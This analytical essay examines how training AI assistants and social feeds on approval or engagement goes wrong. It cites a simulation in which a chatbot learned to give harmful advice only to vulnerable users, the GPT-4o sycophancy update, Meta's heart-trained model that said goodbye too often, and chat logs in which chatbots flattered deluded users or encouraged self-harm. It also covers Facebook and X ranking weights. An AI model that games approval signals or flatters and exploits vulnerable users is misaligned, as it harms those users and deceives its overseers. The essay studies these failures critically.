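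No real users took part in the experiment. The researchers decided which simulated users were vulnerable and how those users would rate answers, so the experiment can't measure how common such ratings are. The researchers reply that the result matters even if such users are rare. That is fair, but rarity also affects how much a model can learn from them. In the simulation, every therapy conversation involved a harmful urge and every conversation could produce a rating. On a real service, few conversations involve such an urge, and most users never rate anything. Developers usually reward a model for helpfulness and safety as well as approval.

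### Why an average can hide the harm

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are vulnerable. Ratings run from 0 to 1. The vulnerable users give safe answers 0.5 and harmful answers 0.9. If a new version gives harmful answers to those 20 people and changes nothing for the rest, the mean rating changes by

$$\frac{20}{1000} \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.008$$

A company that compares the two versions will see a small improvement. Testing on more people would only make the company more confident that the improvement is real.

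The same arithmetic shows why the assistant learns to be selective. Suppose the other 980 users rate safe answers 0.7 and harmful answers 0.3. The old version's mean rating is 0.696. A version that gives everyone harmful answers scores 0.312, and training would quickly eliminate it. A version that gives harmful answers only to the 20 scores 0.704, the highest of the three.

Breaking the ratings down by user might not expose the problem. The 20 people would show the largest rise in ratings, so they would look like a minority that the old version had served badly and the new one served well. To find the harm, someone would have to read their conversations or measure something other than approval.

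### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval misled it. It began releasing the failed update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

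OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result, much as the weights in a feed's formula do. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from this account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

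Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which it made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This fits the later tests, in which a memory profile greatly increased agreement in some models but not in others.

The warning signs before the launch were weak. Automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

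OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as part of the training reward and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. This was part of the difficulty, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

One reassuring difference from the simulation is that GPT-4o became more agreeable with people in general, so the problem came to light within days. If it had flattered only one user in 50, far fewer people would have complained, and those best placed to complain would have been enjoying the flattery.

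OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to resent, but it is less clear whether it would help with flattery they come to depend on. In the simulations of recommenders, systems that planned further ahead changed their users more than short-sighted ones did.

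### Training for hearts and for longer chats

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test at Meta, in which only the weight on users' approval changed. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and set the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions.

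| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing.

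Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but this is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in their helpfulness score, and their safety score fell too. The gain is also small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Still, on a real service, training on users' approval led the model to exploit a pattern that nobody wanted. The researchers found no manipulation. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be especially open to influence, but the researchers did not break the results down by how vulnerable users were.

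Companion chatbots had used engagement more directly two years earlier. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked with an app from Chai Research whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept chatting. For each turn, the chatbot wrote several replies, usually four, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted engagement:

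$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \,\in\, \{r_1, \dots, r_4\}} P(\text{engagement} \mid r, \text{conversation so far})$$

This method is engagement-based ranking applied to a chatbot's own drafts instead of other people's posts. It made conversations up to 70% longer, even though the researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself.

A 30-day test compared different signs of engagement and found that the replies that kept people talking longest weren't the ones that did most to bring them back. Choosing replies that were likely to keep the conversation going made chats 23.6% longer and increased the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject by asking for another one made chats only 3.6% longer but increased that share by 24.7%. Combining the two signals increased it by 30.3%.

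The chatbot was primitive by today's standards, and these figures are mainly of historical interest. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who found a chatbot captivating would talk to it for longer and return more often, but they didn't test whether this left anyone better off. Comparing their work with Meta's also shows that an assistant's behavior depends heavily on which user reaction a company rewards. Rewarding hearts produced an assistant that ended conversations too soon, while rewarding continued chatting produced one that prolonged them.

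### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found evidence that people sometimes give higher ratings to advice that is worse for them, which makes approval a less safe training signal. In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, some participants got advice that endorsed a person's behavior in a conflict, and others got advice that criticized it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

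After the live chat, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than users of the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined dilemmas, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who got sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got critical advice.

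Yet participants rated the sycophantic advice 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called such models "objective" or "fair". Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment. A warm tone didn't change that effect either.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so part of the gap could come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral answers as agreement. No outsiders judged who was at fault in the live conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. Each person had only one conversation, and the main results concern what people said they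 would do.

Even so, these results show the problem with training on ratings more directly than the GPT-4o incident does. The answers that made people less willing to apologize also got better ratings, so a developer who used those ratings as a reward would train the model to give more such answers, whether or not anyone intended it.

#### Longer use

A single conversation can't show the effects of daily use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

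The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. An earlier version of the paper reported small benefits from voice after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the assigned condition affected how long people used it. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Once people are matched on usage, the groups being compared are therefore no longer random.

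People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their assigned condition, were lonelier at the end of the trial, spent less time with others and were more dependent on the chatbot. The extra use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot for company. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. It gives some reason to doubt that using a chatbot with a different voice for a few minutes a day has large effects within a month. But it didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, so it can't show what effects a month of flattery has.

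The most alarming evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users whose conversations showed signs of delusion. Most of the users, or their families, had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some believed they had discovered new laws of physics or awakened a conscious machine. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

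A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they otherwise did. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

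These correlations don't establish that chatbots caused the delusions or that declarations of love kept people talking. Such declarations may simply be more likely in long, intense conversations. Moore and colleagues also didn't compare these users with heavy users who came to no harm, so we can't tell which patterns are specific to delusional conversations, and they acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. The figure for sycophancy is particularly hard to interpret because it includes messages that merely summarize what the user said, which ordinary assistants do all the time. The logs do show that users like the vulnerable minority in the simulation exist, and that assistants have sometimes responded to them in dangerous ways.

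Some people also rely on assistants despite knowing the risks. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Many had started with practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. They valued having someone to talk to at any hour for little or no money, often because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden friends. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbots despite recognizing both. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it casts some doubt on the idea that manipulation works only while people are unaware of it. It also suggests that an assistant that refused to discuss personal problems could leave some people with less support than they have now.

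### Does knowing the user make an assistant more persuasive?

An assistant could also use what it knows about people to change their minds on a chosen subject. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, human or AI, received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants moved toward their opponent's side were about 81% higher with GPT-4 when it had these facts than with a human who didn't. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was small enough to be due to chance.

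Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect from personalization in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalization added less than one percentage point, on average, to the change in people's views. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to fill its answers with information, changed people's views much more.

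These results conflict less than they appear to. The 81% compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes any general advantage GPT-4 has over people as well as the effect of personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of the information by comparing personalized models with unpersonalized ones, and their sample was large enough to measure a small effect precisely. Jiang and colleagues' experiment on mutual influence had a similar result: a chatbot that knew about its opponent changed people's positions barely more than one that didn't. The best estimate is therefore that a short profile makes political arguments only slightly more persuasive.

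This doesn't settle the question for assistants that learn from approval. All three experiments gave the model a position to argue for and measured how much people changed their views. The assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulation had the easier task of recognizing which users would reward bad advice. Personal information might be very useful for that even if it does little to make arguments more persuasive. A profile of age and education also reveals much less than months of conversations about someone's marriage, health and work, and no experiment has yet tested what an assistant could do with a record like that.

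### Where the mechanism is stronger than in feeds

A recommender that changes someone's taste has to wait for its reward, as in the poker example, but an assistant can be rewarded for misleading a user immediately. If it falsely says that a booking succeeded, the user may approve of the answer before discovering that there is no ticket. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations of only one or two turns, and when they tried training over as many as ten, the training became too unstable to produce much more harm. So short-sighted training, which offers some protection in a feed, offers much less in an assistant.

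Assistants also get better clues than feeds about who is vulnerable. A feed has to infer loneliness from what someone watches at 2 a.m., while users often tell an assistant outright that they are lonely. This makes users easier to exploit than the paid raters developers traditionally employ. A model usually has no information about the individual rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When it replies to a user, however, its context includes that person's messages and any stored memories, so it can write the exact reassurance they want.

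The mechanism is weaker in other respects. Feeds learn from nearly everything people do on the platform, while explicit ratings of an assistant's answers are rare. If only one message in 1,000 gets a heart, a small group of vulnerable users will produce very few training examples. A company could avoid this problem by training on signals that every conversation produces, such as its length or whether the user returns the next day. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a future signal, though they warn that such long-term outcomes are hard to predict from individual answers.

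The largest gap in the evidence is between simulations and real services. Williams and colleagues showed targeting with simulated users, while the studies of GPT-4o and Meta AI involved real users but didn't look for targeting. A direct test would compare two versions of an assistant, one trained with its users' ratings and one without. Both would receive the same requests for advice, with only the signs that the user is dependent or easily led changed. If only the version trained on ratings gave worse advice to users who showed those signs, that would be strong evidence that the training had caused it.

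## Whose values did engagement-based ranking serve?

Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often because of how much its developers had decided a heart reaction should count. Companies that run feeds have been making similar decisions for much longer, and leaks and code releases have revealed some of the weights they chose. These weights make it harder to claim that a personalized feed simply gives each person what they want.

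Suppose a feed has two posts to rank for one user. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B has a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply.

| Weighting | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and replies count equally | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| A reply counts ten times as much as a like | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43 |

If $w$ is the number of likes that a reply is worth, post B ranks first when

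$$0.03 + 0.04w > 0.10 + 0.01w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{7}{3} \approx 2.3$$

The four probabilities are specific to this user, but $w$ is the same for everyone, and someone at the company has to set it. More data on users won't determine $w$, because their past behavior shows how likely they are to reply, not how much a reply is worth. The formula also counts a reply that thanks the author and one that insults the author as the same event.

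### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would put more emphasis on contact with friends and family and less on videos and other material that people watch passively. He said research showed that such contact was better for people's well-being. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe how the company scored "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook multiplied the points by a number that depended on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

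Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used the answers to adjust its ranking weights, according to internal documents described by KEYT, a California television station. People said that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The change seemed to serve both users' well-being and the business, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to Facebook.

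By the company's measures, the change worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed, and in tests that August the number of daily users mostly improved. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Publishers and politicians adapted to the new weights. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80% because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

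The people making these complaints had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigns. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own data, finding that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. If parties across a country write angrier posts, even people who never comment will see them. Experiments that change only some users' feeds miss this kind of effect.

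The "angry" emoji is a small example of the same problem. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. Facebook reasoned that choosing a reaction took an extra step and so suggested a stronger impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). That is a reasonable way to measure strength, but it counts anger as much as love. Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, which reprints part of the *Post* story, says the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

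Another part of the formula, which Facebook called "downstream MSI", had even less to do with the user's tastes. It raised a post in the user's feed if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank highly for a user who had no interest in it.

Facebook reduced this component for posts about health and civic issues in the spring of 2020, after early tests suggested that doing so limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

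Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change isn't the source of the world's divisions, many of which predate the platform. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization in general, but it doesn't address the narrower criticism that the company knew the weights favored hostile content and kept them partly to protect engagement.

### The numbers in X's code

When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that in the first version a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*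 lists the revised weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which reduced a reply's worth to 27 likes. The code also favored people who paid Twitter, multiplying the scores of subscribers' posts by two to four regardless of what the reader thought of them.

X later replaced Twitter's ranking model with one based on Grok, but people still set the weights. The company published those weights and much more of its code in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the release, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

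The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already done so. Many people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. Each weight therefore partly corrects for how common the action is, and outsiders can't easily separate that correction from a judgment about how much the action should matter.

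Other settings are also the same for every user. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account, and by 0.625 if it's the second post by the same author. It then uses a single number, currently 0.65, to balance high scores against variety. Some users might want a different balance. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged a news feed as a whole and weighed qualities such as trustworthiness and relevance against each other. A formula that scores one post at a time can't represent that kind of preference, so X chooses the balance for its users.

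The weights also keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the December 2026 code by a user named Mick, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the penalty became weaker relative to a like, falling from about 86 likes to 79. A reply to a post by a mutual follower had a weight of 20 in both releases, so its value fell from 40 likes to 28.

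Publishing the weights makes this discussion possible, which is more than most platforms allow. But outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, warned that an earlier 2026 release was less transparent than it looked. Older versions contained readable references to Elon Musk's posts and to political parties, while a bias in the newer system could be hidden inside the trained model.

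### Did Twitter's users want what its algorithm chose?

Weights and memos show what companies rewarded. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether users agreed. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked people about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

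| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The algorithm made readers feel angrier, but also slightly happier. GPT-4 labeled the tweets separately, with similar results, so the findings on content don't depend only on readers' impressions.

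The last two rows of the table matter most here. Across all tweets, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the latest posts from accounts they followed, but for political tweets they preferred the latest posts. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so more use didn't mean people were happier with everything they saw.

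Milli and colleagues then built each person an alternative feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

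This result complicates any plan to replace clicks with stated preferences. Twitter's algorithm provoked people partly by showing them tweets from their opponents. A feed built on what they asked for would provoke them less but might also confirm what they already believed, much like a sycophantic assistant. This trade-off may be avoidable. When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers tried choosing the least hostile one instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. However, the preference for civility came from the researchers rather than from the users' ratings.

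The pool also contained only twenty tweets, and the algorithm had chosen about half of them. People might have welcomed polite posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study captured their feeds at particular moments, so it can't show how the algorithm affected them over time.

### Values and amplification on X

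In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values in general, rather than whether they wanted to see particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, who rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, security and protecting nature. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed and from the accounts they followed, and a language model labeled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, an effect they call amplification.

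To compare people's values with their feeds, they used Spearman's rank correlation. For 19 values without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_k d_k^2}{1140}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between the positions of value $k$ in two rankings. If the person's ranking and the feed's are identical, $\rho$ is 1. If they are exact opposites, it is −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

| Compared with users' stated values | Overall | Democrats | Republicans |
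|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | +0.302 | no party difference | no party difference |
| Amplification by the algorithm | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the users liked | – | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the users reposted | – | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts the users replied to | – | −0.070 | +0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. It favored posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The correlation between people's values and what the algorithm promoted was only weakly negative, but a system that fitted people's values would produce a clearly positive one.

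The amplification estimates seem to be averages for each value across users, not estimates for each person. If so, they are stronger evidence of a general tilt in X's ranking, which didn't match what many users said they cared about, than of errors about individual users. Such a tilt is another way a personalized feed can apply one set of priorities to everyone.

Epstein and colleagues think replies are the likely cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts that didn't, often to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that learns from angry replies could show people more posts that make them angry, which would produce more replies. The posts Democrats replied to were slightly at odds with their values, while those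 Republicans replied to weren't, which could explain why the algorithm fitted Republicans better. In a replication, amplification was slightly aligned with Republicans' values (+0.037) but still conflicted with Democrats' (−0.199).

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The study was observational and didn't test the effect of changing the weight on replies. The data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of these actions were replies, the pattern rests on about 65 replies. X also hadn't published the weights it was using in the fall of 2024.

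The popularity of posts across X could instead explain the partisan gap. The posts that got the most engagement mostly expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a ranking that favored popular posts would have suited Republicans better even if no Democrat had replied in anger. Gauthier and colleagues had already found in an experiment that X's algorithm favored conservative posts. In *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, published in Fast Company Middle East, the study's researchers call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". They are more careful in the paper, which says that future work must test the mechanism causally.

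X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted the explanation but said it was out of date. In a reply quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger). He said that in July 2026 X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

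The published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen, and only for original posts by people who follow each other. That could still matter a lot. For example, if a friend's vacation photo has a 2% chance of a reply and a stranger's provocative post has a 4% chance, the photo used to score 0.10 on replies alone, while the stranger's post scored 0.15 after the 0.75 multiplier for strangers. With the change, the photo scores 0.40 and the stranger's post still scores 0.15.

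The claim about ragebait is harder to assess because it depends on how X defined and counted ragebait. But if Bier is right, X greatly reduced how much ragebait people saw by changing one number. Users didn't have to change their behavior or values, and they had no vote on the earlier setting.

### Is engagement what users choose?

Platforms have a serious defense of engagement-based ranking. Nobody forces people to reply to posts or reopen the app the next day. Behavior is also harder to fake than survey answers, since someone may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows every night. Critics who want platforms to serve users' "real" values have no agreed way to measure them. If a feed built on survey answers drove people away, it would be odd to insist that they truly wanted it.

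Some of the evidence supports this. People preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, though only slightly. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to X's algorithm increased engagement, which is hard to explain if people found it useless. The stated-preference feed also had a flaw that clicks would not have revealed, since it still showed attacks on the other side.

But the defense treats engagement as one kind of behavior when it includes several. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the posts people liked agreed with their stated values, but the posts they replied to mostly didn't. The agreement with likes would be surprising if the surveys had only recorded how people wanted to appear. So people's actions conflict with each other as well as with what they say. A platform that says it follows what users do still has to decide, when it sets its weights, whether to follow the likes or the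 replies.

People can also choose to reply to a post without wanting more like it. Someone who cares about refugees may answer a cruel post about them because of that value, and the feed may then show them more cruel posts. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the X study, says in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the engagement ranking and feeds that users arranged by their own chosen values.

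The strongest defense of engagement-based ranking is the difficulty of measuring what people want. Surveys are rare and expensive, people's answers may not predict what they will enjoy, and ranking by stated values can also create filter bubbles. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matches a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". There may be no single correct measure of what a feed should give someone.

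Even with that uncertainty, engagement isn't a neutral default, because any set of weights is also a measure of value. Companies chose measures that were easy to collect and closely tied to whether people came back. Users' values affected the ranking through their behavior and sometimes through surveys, but the weights determined how much those values counted. When Stepanov's team proposed a change to limit false and divisive content, Facebook already had a measure for deciding whether to launch it, the number of points the feed would lose.

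## Which value choices remain when every user gets a tailored assistant?

Feeds predict what each user will do but weight those predictions the same way for everyone. Personalized alignment would tailor the weights too. If an assistant learned from each user how much bluntness, caution or tradition matters to them, no company would have to set the weights for everybody, which would seem to solve the problem with Facebook's points and X's multipliers.

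### The case for tailoring

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. It criticizes the usual practice of training assistants on pooled ratings. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, the trained assistant will favor directness with everyone.

The training method can make this worse than it sounds. Developers commonly fit the reward $r$ so that the chance of a rater preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

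$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A 60–40 split then gives the direct answer a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the assistant move further from the model it started as. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the assistant ends up giving the direct one

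$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times as often as the other. With $\beta = 1$ that is 1.5 times, so 40% of answers still have caveats. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 58 times, and fewer than 2% do. A sizable minority of raters has almost vanished from the assistant's behavior, though nobody decided to ignore them.

Few people are in the majority on everything. If 60% of people share the majority taste on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and directness, only about 22% share it on all three. Gârbacea compares the result to making shoes in a single size.

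A single standard is also less impartial than it looks. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, point out that in one well-known project the five busiest contractors supplied half of the training data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and argue that developers have always personalized assistants to a few contractors following the company's instructions. Gârbacea cites evidence of the effect on language models. The opinions they express are closer to those of liberal, educated, Western people than to those of other groups, and a model asked what a wedding looks like tends to describe a Western one.

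Gârbacea also appeals to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply here because reward models use numerical scores, not rankings. The idea that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral about values still carries over. That idea seems right, but it would favor tailoring only if tailoring were neutral.

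Gârbacea answers some critics well. Some object that current assistants already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that these users have never tried the alternative and that averages hide the people an assistant serves badly. Others object to the cost, and Gârbacea replies that one graphics processor can already serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a shared model. The reply on manipulation is weaker. Gârbacea argues that forcing everyone into the majority's preferences is also manipulation because it homogenizes people. Pooled training certainly influences people, but an assistant that knows nothing about its users can't pick out the gullible ones the way the simulated therapy chatbot learned to.

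The central claim is that tailoring helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for tone and length, since neither user loses anything if one gets bullet points and the other gets paragraphs. Gârbacea reports gains of 15 to 30% over unpersonalized models on a benchmark of personalized text tasks. But the claim covers only users, and some answers affect people outside the conversation.

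### Two parents ask about a vaccine

Suppose two parents, Anna and Ben, each ask an assistant whether to vaccinate their one-year-old against measles. According to their profiles, Anna trusts her pediatrician and likes short answers with numbers, while Ben prefers natural remedies, distrusts drug companies and wants to make his own decisions.

Anna gets a short recommendation to vaccinate. For Ben, the assistant could write at least two answers. One also recommends the vaccine, but addresses his distrust by citing safety studies that drug companies didn't fund. The other calls vaccination a personal decision, opens with the rare side effects, and mentions only near the end that measles can kill. Every sentence in the second answer could be true. Both answers fit Ben's profile, and nothing in it determines which one he should get.

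The developer settles it, through a series of decisions. Some of them would also come up if every parent got the same assistant.

| What the developer decides | In this case | With one standard for all |
|---|---|---|
| What is fact and what is value | Whether to correct or respect Ben's view that the vaccine is the bigger danger | The same decision |
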